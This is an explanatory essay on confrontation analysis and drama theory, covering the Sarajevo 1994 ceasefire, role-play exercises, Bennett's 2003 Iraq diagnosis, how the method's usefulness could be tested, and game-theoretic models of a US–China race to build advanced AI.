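Howard proposed that a commander should plan a peace operation as a linked sequence of confrontations, just as armies learn to plan a war as a linked sequence of battles. The aim of each confrontation is compliance: the other parties do what the commander's mission requires, willingly if possible. The commander has won when they comply well enough for the troops to leave.

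Howard thought Western forces needed this idea because few opponents could fight them in open battle after the Cold War. A weaker party could avoid battle and still get in their way, for instance by blocking a road. Soldiers then had to bargain, which armies had traditionally left to politicians and had hardly trained for.

In a confrontation, bombardment mainly serves to show the other side what will happen if it refuses. Destroying too much weakens the threat, because a commander cannot threaten a target that is already gone. Secrecy is useful in war but can do harm in a confrontation, since the other side has to understand the threat. Howard adds that threats use fewer resources than promises. Twenty local officers can all threaten to call in the same few aircraft, but a promise of aid uses up supplies whenever it succeeds. This advantage depends on the threats working, however, and would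 disappear if several opponents resisted at once.

In his example of linked confrontations, an ethnic militia has agreed to stop attacking villages and let people travel, in return for aid. But its roadblocks stay up, and its leaders blame local groups. The UN commander suspects that the leaders are giving way to followers who don't want displaced villagers to return. He sends officers to confront the men at each roadblock, tells the leaders that he is helping them enforce their own policy, and announces that policy on local television. The leaders now come under pressure from him as well as from their followers. Each officer has a separate options table, but the position he takes must support the commander's.

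After Howard wrote the book, further research in Bosnia found that officers of the NATO-led force were already winning confrontations every day without his method. They had adapted procedures for aiming artillery to plan how to "target" a mayor or police chief who refused to protect returning refugees. Howard expected a method designed for confrontations to work better. The finding supports his view of what peacekeepers do, but also suggests that experienced officers can manage without an options table.

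### Sarajevo, February 1994

On 5 February 1994 a bomb exploded in Sarajevo's market square, killing 69 people by Howard's count. The Bosnian Serbs, who were shelling the city from the surrounding hills, denied responsibility and blamed its mainly Muslim defenders. Lieutenant General Sir Michael Rose, the British commander of the UN force in Bosnia, set out to get both sides to cease fire and the Serbs to withdraw their heavy weapons. The United States and France were pressing for a NATO ultimatum backed by air strikes. Rose feared that strikes would end his relief work and put UN staff in danger.

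The Bosnian government also wanted to avoid a ceasefire, because it hoped that outrage over the bomb would bring Western forces in on its side. President Alija Izetbegovic told his commanders to stay away from the talks. Rose let him know that if they stayed away, he would publicly blame the Muslims for the bomb and for blocking a ceasefire. The table gives the main options at that point, as Howard reconstructed them. "Open" means a party took no position on an option.

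| | UN commander's position | Serbs' position | Government's position | Threatened future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN blames the Muslims | No | Open | No | Yes |
| UN blames the Serbs | No | No | Yes | No |
| UN calls air strikes on the Serbs | No | No | Yes | No |
| Serbs cease fire and withdraw weapons | Yes | No | Open | No |
| Serbs retaliate against UN staff | No | No | Open | No |
| Government ceases fire | Yes | Open | No | No |

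Before Rose made this threat, he had a deterrence dilemma with both sides, because each preferred continued fighting to his ceasefire. The threat worked on the government, which needed foreign sympathy. It put no pressure on the Serbs, who would have been delighted to see him carry it out. Rose would have disliked carrying it out, because he would have lost his impartiality, but Howard thinks his anger made the threat believable. Izetbegovic broke off an interview with CNN, and his government came to the talks and accepted the ceasefire.

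NATO then issued its ultimatum, and the threatened future became air strikes followed by Serb retaliation against UN staff. Howard found the following dilemmas at each stage.

| | UN commander | Bosnian government | Bosnian Serbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government refuses to talk | Deterrence, trust | Deterrence, trust | None |
| Commander threatens to blame the Muslims | Deterrence (with the Serbs only), rejection, threat, trust | Deterrence, rejection, trust | None |
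| NATO issues its ultimatum | Deterrence, rejection, threat, trust | Deterrence, trust, cooperation, positioning | None |

Howard drew a second table, covering the governments involved, to explain why even an ultimatum left the Serbs without a dilemma. The United States could bomb the Serbs, Russia could back them against NATO, and Britain could publicly oppose the bombing to protect its troops. The Serbs expected Russia to take their side and the West to make concessions rather than risk a clash with Moscow. On this reading, the ultimatum worried Britain, America and Russia more than it worried the Serbs.

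That changed after the British prime minister, John Major, visited Moscow. A Russian envoy offered the Serbs his country's backing, and Russian troops to supervise the withdrawal, if they accepted NATO's terms, implying that they might otherwise face NATO alone. The Serbs now had deterrence and rejection dilemmas that they could see no way to solve, so they accepted. Crowds cheered the Russian soldiers when they arrived. Everyone now held the same position, but both Bosnian sides would still have preferred to resume fighting at some point, so Howard describes their compliance as apparent rather than actual.

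### Whether the analysis would have helped

Howard answers this by imagining the same crisis with a commander who knows confrontation analysis. At first, events go much as they did in reality. The commander sees that he cannot put pressure on the government, asks his staff what its policy depends on, and arrives at the same threat. But he plans the threat in advance and could present it as a way to stop the government from ruining its own case abroad, which might have won more willing support.

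In the second part, Rose spent the ten days of the ultimatum offering the Serbs easier terms on where they could keep their weapons, but this failed. In the rerun, the commander also draws the governments' table. He sees that the Serbs are relying on Russia, and that Russia fears a confrontation with NATO. With his superiors' approval, he tells the Serbs that Russia will back down, that NATO cannot abandon a public ultimatum, and that Britain will stop opposing air strikes once they begin. The Serbs give in.

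Howard concludes that the commander might have succeeded sooner and with fewer concessions, even if the final result had been much the same. He acknowledges that this evidence is weak, since he worked from published accounts and interviewed nobody about their part in this crisis. He also says that hindsight makes the rerun "questionable, if not useless, as a test".

Howard is right to be cautious. Rose had thought of the first threat without any analysis. The second part would have worked only if the Serbs had believed a UN general's forecast of Russian policy, but they gave way after hearing from Russia itself. Howard also knew what Russia would do, while an analyst at the time would have had to guess. Howard's commander overcomes his dislike of air strikes by adopting the preferences of his political superiors. An officer who expected the strikes to endanger his own staff might have found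 that harder, and the Serbs might have noticed his reluctance.

The governments' table is the more persuasive part of the case. It suggests that better terms would achieve little while the Serbs were counting on Russia, and an analyst could have raised that possibility before anyone knew how the crisis would end. Someone who looked only at Rose's negotiations could have thought instead that the Serbs wanted better terms.

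### How a session runs

Howard demonstrated a confrontation analysis session in a short play, which DERA staged at a seminar in February 1998. In the play, a British general commanding a UN force in an invented North African country has a press conference in the afternoon. He sits down for an hour with his chief of staff and a civilian analyst, who has only a flipchart. The plot is a fictionalized version of the Sarajevo crisis, so the play shows how Howard wanted the method to work and is not a record of its use.

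The analyst first asks what the general has to decide in the next hour and what he is trying to achieve. He then asks who the parties are, what each could do, what each demands, and what each will do if the others refuse. He puts the answers into an options table and adds a column for what will happen if present policies continue. The general then says how he thinks each party ranks the columns. The analyst may question an answer, but accepts it once he is sure the general has understood the question. The general is responsible for every assumption, and anything he doesn't know becomes a question for his intelligence staff.

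They next look for dilemmas, and the general chooses which to remove and how. In the play, he finds that the country's president no longer wants a ceasefire and that none of his current threats will change the president's mind. He considers publicly blaming the president for a massacre but realises that the president may think he is bluffing, so he works out how to convince him before telephoning. Once the president gives way, they draw a new table and turn to the rebels.

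Howard describes this as a cycle of four steps: draw the table, choose the dilemmas to remove, act, and draw the table again. A commander should plan several cycles ahead but expect to revise the plan, because a confrontation can change the parties in unforeseen ways. An hour is enough only for a broad policy. Howard hoped that commanders would eventually have trained analysts on staff, who would draw more detailed tables with officers at lower levels. Bryant later recommended mapping the wider set of parties and issues before choosing one dispute to analyse, which makes a group less likely to spend its hour on the wrong one.

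### Playing the other side

A commander can test a plan by having people play the parties. Howard called his way of preparing the players "immersive briefing". Each player, or team of up to about five, receives notes like those a new office-holder gets from a predecessor. The notes cover the party's history, values and current aims, its relations with the others, and everyone's options, positions and stated intentions in each dispute. As in a hypergame, the briefings differ and include what a party believes about the others' beliefs.

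The teams work in separate rooms and deal with each other through meetings, e-mails or mock press conferences. They have no script and score no points. They may change their position or invent an option, but they have to convince the others that the change is real. Howard suggested playing the exercise twice, first strictly by the briefings and then more freely. He also advised changing the names in a past case, because players tend to copy what the real people did. For DERA, he wrote an experimental set of briefings on Bosnia that players could explore on a computer by clicking on pictures of the parties.

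If an exercise suggests that an opponent has no choice but to comply, Howard tells users to challenge that conclusion, because an opponent in that position has every reason to look for another way out. Players may find one that the analyst missed. But when one side's staff write all the briefings, the exercise starts from their view of the opponent, which may leave out an option, as the French command's did in 1940.

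### Rupert Smith and the later record

The method's best-known supporter is General Sir Rupert Smith, who took command of the UN force in Bosnia in early 1995, a year after the market bombing. The Independent's review, *The Utility of Force, by Rupert Smith*, treats that experience as crucial to understanding how he sees the world. In the book, Smith thanks Howard for a seminar in 1998 and for later discussions, which he writes allowed him, for the first time, to understand his experiences within a theoretical model. This is valuable testimony from someone who had done the job. But his command in Bosnia had ended before the seminar, so it shows only that the theory helped him make sense of decisions he had already made.

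Smith says in *General Sir Rupert Smith Interviewed by Jeffrey McCausland* (2007) that "war no longer exists", though confrontation, conflict and combat do. McIntyre explains in a review for *The Spectator* that Smith means armies no longer settle international disputes in one great battle, but fight "amongst the people" to create conditions in which others can reach a political goal by other means. This is close to Howard's thesis, but an officer could accept all of it without listing options or looking for dilemmas, as confrontation analysis does.

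A program called Confrontation Manager made the technical part easier by finding the dilemmas in an options table and describing ways to remove them. Andrew Tait, who had suggested the DERA project, wrote most of it in consultation with Howard, and it went on sale in 2005. Most of its users have been in defence. Howard was working on another program when he died in 2008.

John Curry and the former military analyst Mike Young wrote the 92-page *The Confrontation Analysis Handbook* (2018) for the History of Wargaming Project. According to the publisher's description, the method "fell into obscurity" after Smith's book, and ten years of work in the defence sector then developed it further. The handbook's cases include the Iranian nuclear crisis of 2010–15 and the euro crisis of 2011. One variant uses the Libyan civil war to show how to quantify dilemmas. In another, players write their own cards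 for a wargame about cyber conflict around the South China Sea.

A newer version of the method adds a "sufficiency dilemma", which a party faces when its threat does not put enough pressure on an opponent. This restores much of the old deterrence dilemma, which Bryant's simpler set had merged into the persuasion dilemma.

The publisher says that all the handbook's cases have served in "real training and research", which is a more modest claim than saying that negotiators used the method during those crises. The note about the author in Howard's book says that people applied his methods to the first strategic arms agreement, to Vietnam, and to many business and government problems. Academics could have done so without the participants knowing.

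The firmest evidence that confrontation analysis has been used is that DERA paid for research and held a seminar, a company sold the software, and Smith acknowledged his debt to Howard. Consultants have also worked for organisations in live disputes, but they usually disguise the client when they publish. They have good reason to, since an options table may reveal which threats the client does not mean to carry out. Outsiders must therefore rely on the consultants' word for what the client did next.

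### Health services and mediation

Bryant and his colleague Darwin used immersive briefing in health management, in exercises they described in 2003 and 2004. One concerned a new structure for delivering services that would require several organisations to work together. Participants played the organisations, and the pressure on each came only from what the others did. The aim was to bring out tensions between the organisations and help the people who would run the service build working relationships. In the other exercise, players also had to cope with outside events.

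A role-play could plausibly meet these modest aims. A manager who learns in an exercise that a partner has good reason to withhold staff can raise the problem before patients are affected. To find out whether the exercise improved the new service, researchers would have to follow the managers afterwards and compare them with others who had held only ordinary planning meetings.

Howard also adapted the method for mediation, in which an analyst helps all the parties and shows everyone the same table. In his illustration, a team of negotiators wants to promise another force certain support, but the team that would have to supply it is not sure it can. Each team says it will hold out, although each would rather give in than have the talks fail. The mediator asks each team whether it believes the other, so he does not need to judge whether either is bluffing. He invites a team that is not believed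 to offer better reasons and evidence. Howard expects both teams to end up appealing to shared interests, and so to think of compromises. In this case, the compromise is that the negotiators make no formal commitment and the suppliers promise to do their best. The mediator then draws a new table and asks whether each side trusts the other to keep its word.

### Whose compliance

In most of Howard's work, however, the analyst serves one party in private, and the others learn only what that party chooses to tell them. Howard knew that many people would find this Machiavellian, and the Sarajevo case shows why. His analysis treats the government of a besieged city as a "non-compliant" party and looks for the best point to apply pressure. The threat was to blame the government's own side for the bomb. An options table can record whether a party would fear such an accusation, but not whether the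 accusation is true. Howard refers to evidence that the government's side was responsible, but in 2003 judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found by a majority that the shell had come from Serb-held territory.

Howard replies that everyone pursues private strategies, even inside courts and committees, and that condemning them mostly produces hypocrisy. He argues that people who want willing agreement have to appeal to common interests, and that institutions such as the law grow out of these appeals. This argument is most convincing when the stronger party needs lasting cooperation. When threats are enough, the stronger party has less reason to look for common interests. The Bosnian government, for example, accepted the ceasefire under a threat while still preferring to break it.

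He accepts that private use will seem right only where the parties have no common organisation or purpose, and where "we approve of the purposes our side is pursuing". He thought Western forces met this condition when they defended what President George Bush had called the New World Order. Opponents who dispute those purposes have no reason to agree that private use is right.

Open mediation avoids this difficulty, but the other parties will suspect whoever pays the mediator. Howard proposes an independent unit, funded by an organisation to which all the parties belong and kept separate from its policymakers, much as courts are. A company or a military coalition could set one up. In Bosnia in 1994, the UN came closest to being such an organisation, but the Bosnian Serbs were not members, and the UN commander was himself a party to the confrontation.

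## Evidence on prediction, diagnosis and usefulness

In 1999 Howard argued from theory that confrontation analysis would make "striking improvements" possible in peace operations, even though commanders were already winning confrontations without it. A commander would also want evidence, and the most convincing kind would be a record of correct predictions. In a 2004 paper, Bennett asked whether a theory of people's choices can produce such a record and, if not, what might make the theory worth using.

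### Which predictions to expect

No outcome can count against a theory that fits every outcome, however comforting the theory may be after the event. Bennett wanted more from confrontation analysis, but he thought critics often asked for the wrong kind of prediction.

He borrowed some distinctions from Michael Nicholson, who had written on the logic of prediction in international relations. The distant future is sometimes easier to predict than the near future. It is easy to say that hardly any of today's adults will be alive in a hundred years, but hard to say which of them will be alive in twenty. A whole system can also be easier to predict than its parts. An oak will almost certainly have lost its leaves by winter, but nobody can say when a particular leaf will fall. Similarly, an economist may forecast where a market will settle without knowing what any one trader will do. Conflicts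 between a few governments are harder to predict in this way, because one leader's unexpected decision can change the whole result.

Bennett argues that complete information would often not be enough to predict how a conflict will end, although forecasters usually blame their failures on missing information, especially about what the parties are thinking. Even if an analyst knew that two states saw their dispute as a game of Chicken and understood each other's preferences perfectly, any of the four outcomes could still occur. But the analyst could expect each state to try to commit itself so firmly that it could not back down, and to exaggerate its willingness to fight. Bennett calls this a conditional prediction of behaviour. It depends on the parties seeing the game as the analyst says they do, and it covers a range of likely tactics but not who will win.

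Such a prediction is informative only if the analyst would expect something else in a different game. In the prisoner's dilemma, neither state doubts that the other would arm in response, so they need believable promises more than believable threats, and might offer inspections. In a stag hunt, they would mainly try to reassure each other. An analyst who had diagnosed Chicken would have reason to reconsider if both sides spent months discussing inspections. One angry speech would be much weaker evidence, since a government may bluster in any of these games.

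Bennett also describes how two people in a laboratory, A and B, can play the same game with different aims. They play repeatedly and cannot talk. A assumes that the point is to beat B, while B assumes that they are a team trying to win as much as possible from the experimenter. At first, A gains at B's expense, which makes no sense to B, who gets angry and starts to punish A. A is not offended, because he thinks B has finally learned how to play. In an experiment at Sussex University, one player reported that "my partner was a bloody fool and very annoying".

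An analyst who already knew both players' aims could have predicted this sequence, including the anger, but in a real dispute those aims are what the analyst most needs to find out. Laboratory researchers can at least study them directly. *The frames behind the games* (Butler, Burbank and Chisholm, 2011) examined how individual players perceive the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and two games about dividing money. Such work matters for hypergames because an experimenter who knows only the stated payoffs may not know which game the players think they are in.

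### Schrodt's challenge

In October 1985, Palestinian hijackers seized the Italian cruise liner *Achille Lauro*. After the hijacking ended, American aircraft forced down an Egyptian airliner carrying the hijackers away. The political scientist Philip Schrodt read the news reports and immediately wrote down what he thought would follow.

He expected Egypt to protest but do little else, because it depended on American aid, and he expected its president, Hosni Mubarak, to face political trouble. He thought Italy would refuse to extradite the hijackers, would release the Palestinian leader Abu Abbas, and would suffer further attacks on its citizens. He also predicted that the Palestine Liberation Organization would protest, take no other direct action, and not hijack ships again.

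According to Bennett, these forecasts were highly accurate. Schrodt called the analysis perfectly ordinary, but said he knew of no formal model in political science that could come close to it. He was interested in how a computer might reproduce the way people match a new event to patterns they already know. His success raises the question of what a hand-built model of a conflict adds to the analyst's common sense.

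Some of the forecasts were easy. Governments usually protest when their airliners are forced down, and a forecaster who lists enough safe events will score well. The release of Abu Abbas was a better test, since Schrodt wrote that it was not in the news when he predicted it. But this was one analyst's success in one case, and a failed list of forecasts might not have been published. When Kesten Green and a colleague asked experts to forecast decisions in eight conflicts, the experts' unaided judgement was right 32 per cent of the time, only slightly better than chance. Experts who worked systematically from similar past cases were right 46 per cent of the time.

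Intuition is therefore easier to improve on than Schrodt's list suggests, but he was right to use it as the comparison. An options table deserves credit for an analyst's sensible conclusion only if the same analyst would have missed it without the table.

### From behaviour back to reasons

Bennett proposed using the theory in reverse, which he calls diagnosis. The analyst starts with what the parties have said and done and asks which beliefs and preferences could explain it, rather than guessing what they believe and working out what they will do. Each explanation supports a conditional forecast, or prognosis, and the analyst looks for events that would favour one explanation over another. The analyst revises the model as those events happen or fail to happen.

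Confrontation analysis starts from the parties' public positions and stated intentions, which anyone can find in speeches and news reports. An analyst who writes down several explanations during the conflict, and what each would lead to, can be wrong about all of them.

### The Iraq crisis in January 2003

Bennett tried this out on the dispute that led to the invasion of Iraq. The United States and Britain demanded that Saddam Hussein's government give up its weapons of mass destruction, and sought a further United Nations resolution authorising force. Nobody outside the two governments knew whether they would get the resolution, or would attack without it.

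He worked on the model on and off over a few days in late January. He had no special knowledge of the countries or leaders and relied entirely on the media. He later published the analysis as he had filed it at the time, with a commentary written more than a year after the event.

The model has three parties. Saddam can comply fully, defy the demands, or do "enough", a level of partial disarmament that Bennett deliberately left vague. The United States, with Britain, can attack. The third party is the "waverers", governments and UN officials who disliked Saddam but were unsure about supporting a war. The table gives Bennett's six scenarios, with some labels reworded.

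| Scenario | What Saddam does | US and Britain attack | Waverers support the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saddam's position | Does "enough" | No | No |
| US and UN position | Complies fully | No | Yes |
| Joint US and UN threat | Defies | Yes | Yes |
| US threat to act alone if necessary | Anything short of full compliance | Yes | Yes or no |
| US attacks regardless | Anything | Yes | Yes or no |
| Saddam cheats | Defies | No | Yes or no |

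Bennett added assumptions about preferences. If Saddam had to be attacked, he would prefer it to happen without a UN mandate, because this would cause more outrage among Arabs and Muslims. The United States would have liked UN approval but could do without it. Britain wanted approval much more, though not enough to break with the Americans. Saddam would stop disarming, or rearm, if the military pressure ended.

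He then looked for dilemmas.

| Party with the dilemma | Dilemma | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| US and UN | Deterrence | Saddam might prefer military defeat to giving in, especially if the attackers had no UN mandate |
| US | Threat | Saddam might think the US was bluffing, though Bennett thought this unlikely |
| US | Cooperation | Saddam might think the US would attack however much he disarmed |
| Waverers | Rejection | They might prefer partial disarmament to supporting a war |
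| Saddam | Cooperation | He would be tempted to return to defiance once the pressure was off |

The US threat to act alone was aimed at the waverers as well as at Saddam. Most of them did not want a war, but they preferred one with UN approval to one without it. The United States made clear that it would attack anyway, which left them to choose between supporting it and losing influence over the UN's future and the reconstruction of Iraq. Bennett saw this as a game of Chicken in which the Americans had less to lose.

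Bennett found that the Americans and British were ambiguous about what they wanted, sometimes saying that they wanted to disarm Saddam and sometimes that they wanted to remove him. If they were going to remove him anyway, he had no reason to disarm. The moral argument for overthrowing him therefore undermined the promise that he could avoid war by complying. Bennett saw remarkably little effort to make surrender more attractive, apart from half-hearted suggestions that Saddam might leave Iraq for a safe haven. Bennett summed up the tactic as "making him an offer he can't accept", since any failure to disarm could then justify an attack.

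The analysis also offered four explanations for why Saddam had not complied more clearly:

- He believed that the United States would attack whatever he did.
- He believed that partial compliance would satisfy the Americans, as it had before.
- He expected partial compliance to divide the countries opposing him, and would rather face an attack than give in.
- He intended to comply at the last possible moment.

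Partial compliance fits all four explanations, so more of it would not have helped an observer choose between them, but other events might have. If Saddam expected an attack regardless, only a believable promise to leave him in power could have changed his mind. If he thought he had done enough, a clear private warning that he had not should have produced a better offer. If he was trying to divide his opponents, he would have aimed his concessions at the governments closest to changing sides. Bennett's filed notes contain little about which events would distinguish the explanations, although identifying such events is part of his method.

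An analyst could have taken the diagnosis further by using probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all four explanations start out equally likely, at 25 per cent each. The analyst thinks a last-minute concession has an 80 per cent chance if the fourth explanation is right, and a 10 per cent chance under each of the others. If the deadline passes without a concession, the probability of the fourth explanation falls to (0.25 × 0.2) / (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.9), or about 7 per cent, and each of the others rises to about 31 per cent. The analyst would have learned that Saddam was probably not waiting until the last moment to concede, but nothing about which of the other three explanations was right. A group that could not agree on the probabilities could only list the possible explanations.

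### Bennett's verdict

The first of the four questions he set himself was whether confrontation analysis could be used in real time. His answer was an unambiguous yes. He had found the positions and stated intentions in ordinary news reports and produced a usable model in a few days.

The second question was whether the model produced insights that were not obvious. Drawing it up had forced him to make his assumptions explicit, and he saw more clearly the ambiguity in the American and British position and the possible reasons for Saddam's partial compliance. He admitted that he could not easily tell how much he would have seen without the model.

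The third question was whether the analysis still looked reasonable afterwards. He found nothing "embarrassingly wrong" in it, unlike in much of the commentary published at the time. But he thought he should have given more weight to the possibility that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and that the United States was determined to invade anyway.

That omission was serious. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States and its allies sent to look for the weapons, found no stockpiles. It reported in 2004 that Saddam had wanted to escape sanctions while still appearing to have a deterrent, chiefly against Iran. This fifth explanation for his ambiguous conduct depends on a country missing from the model. An analyst who had asked who else was watching Saddam might have added Iran, but it was easy to leave out because the model was built from news reports about a quarrel between Iraq and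 the West.

The fourth question was prediction, on which Bennett claimed least. He had not forecast whether there would be a UN resolution or a war. He had written that self-interest would probably win over the waverers, but that they might become angry enough to prefer the United States to go ahead without them. In March the United States and Britain gave up on the resolution and invaded. Bennett's notes allowed for this outcome, but also for the opposite one. He accepted that a critic could accuse him of being too cautious and trying to cover every possibility, and he thought more work might have helped. He concluded that the method "can at least help in asking the right questions".

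This assessment is candid, and others can check it against the published original notes. But Bennett was badly placed to judge. He chose the dispute, built the model, wrote the questions and assessed the answers. He had also helped to create the method; Howard names him first among the collaborators who worked out its basic ideas with him. The standard of "nothing embarrassingly wrong" is also easy to meet when an analysis leaves the main questions open.

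Bennett could easily have made the experiment much more informative by writing down his unaided opinion before drawing the table, as Schrodt had done, and then giving both documents to someone who did not know which was which. If that reader had found the point about disarming Saddam or removing him only in the second document, there would be some reason to credit the model.

### Experiments and users

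In June 2003, Peter Murray-Jones, Stubbs and Howard presented experimental and mathematical results on the method to a symposium on military command and control. They used drama theory to predict the choices people would make in an experiment. This is a better way to test the theory than looking back at one famous negotiation, which can't show how people usually respond to dilemmas. An experimenter can choose which dilemma people face and compare their responses with a prediction made in advance.

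The people who ran the test still had an interest in the result. Howard founded the theory, and in his book he thanks Murray-Jones for taking a keen interest in the research behind it. Independent researchers would have to get the same results before others could rely on them. They would also need to compare the theory's predictions with those of ordinary game theory and common sense, which may be the same. For example, if players break promises whenever doing so benefits them, that does not show that the theory of dilemmas adds anything.

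The claim behind the arms-race hypergame is that the right policy depends on which game the parties are in. An experiment on disarmament initiatives by Plous, who was outside this group, supports that claim but does not show that an analyst can tell in practice which game the parties are in.

Even a correct theory may be of little use if people find it hard to apply. People have trouble fitting real cases into an options table, and Bennett cites 1990 work on this by Huxham and Eden and by Mitchell and colleagues. He recommends confrontation analysis as more focused, because it tells the user which scenarios to begin with. His Iraq model suggests that this works for him, but a newcomer might have spent the same few days wondering whether to treat Britain as a separate party or how to define "enough".

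Difficulty of use also makes a failed session harder to interpret. If a group learns nothing from an options table, the theory may be wrong, the group may have used the table badly, or the dispute may have been simple enough to understand without it. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher has to record what the group put in the table as well as what it decided.

### What a fair test would measure

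Usefulness is easier to test once it is clear what the method should improve. If it is meant to help parties understand each other, a researcher can ask each party privately to rank a few scenarios, and ask the others to guess that ranking, before and after the session. Each guess can be scored by how many pairs of scenarios it puts in the right order. Four scenarios make six pairs, so random guessing would get three right on average.

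The total score can hide the most important error. In the arms-race hypergame, each state thinks the other has the prisoner's dilemma ranking when it has the stag hunt ranking. These rankings differ only in whether mutual restraint comes above arming alone. Each state would therefore get five of the six pairs of outcomes right, but the error on the sixth would be enough to keep both arming. The researcher should also ask each side what the other will do if it holds back. Both states would get this wrong before the session, and a useful session would change their answer.

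Drama theory adds a complication because it allows the parties' preferences to change while they talk. A guess about the other party's preferences could become correct after the session because the guesser learned something, or because the other party moved towards what the guesser already believed. Researchers could tell which happened by collecting the rankings both before and after the session.

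A test of usefulness needs a comparison group, because an hour of calm discussion might help people understand each other whatever method they used. Some groups, chosen at random, would draw an options table and look for dilemmas. The rest would spend the same time on the same dispute, with an equally skilled facilitator but no table. Members of a group influence each other, so eight groups of five people provide eight observations rather than forty, and detecting a modest benefit would require many groups.

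Parties to a live dispute may refuse to reveal their preferences or lie about them. This is less of a problem in a training exercise, because the organiser writes the briefings. But players may still bring their own aims, as the two players at Sussex did in a game the experimenter had designed. The researcher should therefore ask players what they want rather than assume they have adopted the preferences in their briefing.

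Counting agreements would be a poor substitute for these measures. Suppose one party plans to cooperate because it wrongly believes the other wants to cooperate too. If it discovers the truth during the session, it will protect itself, and there may be no agreement. A researcher counting agreements would then record a failure, even though the method saved that party from its worst result.

When the analyst works privately for one side, the test can focus on how much the other side's replies surprise the client. Before acting, the client would list the replies the other side might make and give each a probability. Clients who had used the method and clients who had not would do this for the same disputes, and an outsider would later score their forecasts. One common rule squares the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), so lower scores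 are better. A client who gave an event a 70 per cent chance would score 0.09 if it happened and 0.49 if it didn't. A client who hedged by always saying 50 per cent would score 0.25 every time, the same as someone who knew nothing about the dispute and did likewise.

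## Disagreement over AI risk drawn as a hypergame

Companies in the United States and China are trying to build more capable AI systems, and each government has to guess how the other will respond. Researchers who model this competition usually consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work as well as people can, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would do it far better. The first country to build such a system might gain a large economic or military lead, but it might also lose control of the system, which could harm every country.

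Whether this leads to a race depends on how each government ranks four possible outcomes: both hold back, both race, only it races, or only its rival races. Published models give different rankings, so advisers who relied on different models would make different predictions about what the governments will do.

### Published models of the race

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but sabotage is the better choice for each country whatever the other does, so both choose it. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes dangers that build up for both countries, such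 as misuse of AI or loss of control.

Root's paper comes from the research organisation RAND, where another team built a model that can produce more than one game. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. One country is certain to develop AGI first and gets v₁, while the other gets v₂ from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c.

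Suppose the other country keeps to the baseline. Doing the same is worth 0.5v₁ + 0.5v₂, and accelerating is worth (1 − x)v₁ + xv₂ − c. Accelerating is therefore better if

(0.5 − x)(v₁ − v₂) > c

With v₁ = 10, v₂ = 2 and x = 0.25, the left side is 2. A cost of c = 1 then gives a prisoner's dilemma, and c = 3 gives a stag hunt. If the other country accelerates, c doesn't affect the choice, because both countries incur it either way. Accelerating is then always the better reply, so a race remains an equilibrium however large c is.

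In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the game is a stag hunt, which they call a "trust dilemma". They start from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race: that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. If so, a rival would have reason to attack an ASI project before it was finished. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its owner's survival if the owner lost control of it. Even under control, it would give a few people enough power to override democratic checks at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer mutual restraint to winning the race.

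Their example gives each state 10 if neither develops ASI, 2 if it develops ASI alone, 1 if both do and 0 if only the other does. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will hold back too. This is why they think an agreement could work even if inspections were far from perfect. But the threshold is this low only because 10 is so much more than 2, and they chose those numbers to illustrate the game.

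They also describe a case in which a rational state would build ASI. The United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds ASI, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. American restraint would not make China less likely to build. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, building is the smaller risk.

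*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) treats a race already under way as the normal case. Each competitor can deploy its system or wait. If a catastrophe would hurt the leader and the follower equally, the harm appears in both payoffs and cancels when a competitor compares leading with following. Tan finds that a greater catastrophe does not slow the race and only widens the range of conditions in which competitors deploy systems they expect to do more harm than good. In Abraham and colleagues' model, c also cancels once the other country has accelerated. The two results appear to conflict because the papers differ over whether the countries can still choose restraint before the race begins.

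Small changes to the payoffs can also matter a great deal. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They then argue that a race is more dangerous than its supporters admit and that a small lead in AI might not let the winner dominate anyone, so they lower the value of racing alone to 3 and mutual racing to 1. They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. But it is still as good as restraint if the other state holds back and better if the other state races, so a state with the slightest doubt about the other would still race. They add that cooperation would bring further benefits, which would make mutual restraint worth more than racing alone.

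All these models treat the two countries alike. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a frontrunner from a laggard. If the two are nearly level and fear falling behind more than catastrophe, both race. If the frontrunner has a comfortable lead, it may prefer to pause, since it will probably win anyway and has more to fear from an accident. The laggard may then race because a cautious frontrunner is easier to overtake. If the cost of losing control is high enough, both pause whatever the other does.

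Some writers doubt that the United States and China have the same goal. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin compares them to hunters after different prey. The United States is pursuing the stag, which is superintelligence, while China is catching hares by using existing AI in factories, hospitals and the developing world. Graylin thinks hunting the stag alone will fail, because rivals would copy a breakthrough before it could bring lasting dominance.

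Calling the competition a stag hunt therefore conveys little unless the writer specifies what the stag is. For Graylin, it is superintelligence, which he thinks the two countries should eventually pursue together. For Katzke and Futerman, it is an agreement not to build superintelligence. In a Fortune commentary (2026), it is partly the prevention of dangerous mistakes and partly the gains from working together.

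| Model | Players | Options | Decisive assumption | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root, starting version | United States and China | Cooperate or sabotage | Sabotage pays whatever the other does | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Abraham and colleagues | Two identical countries | Baseline or accelerated pace | Both see the same gain from being first and the same risk | Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt |
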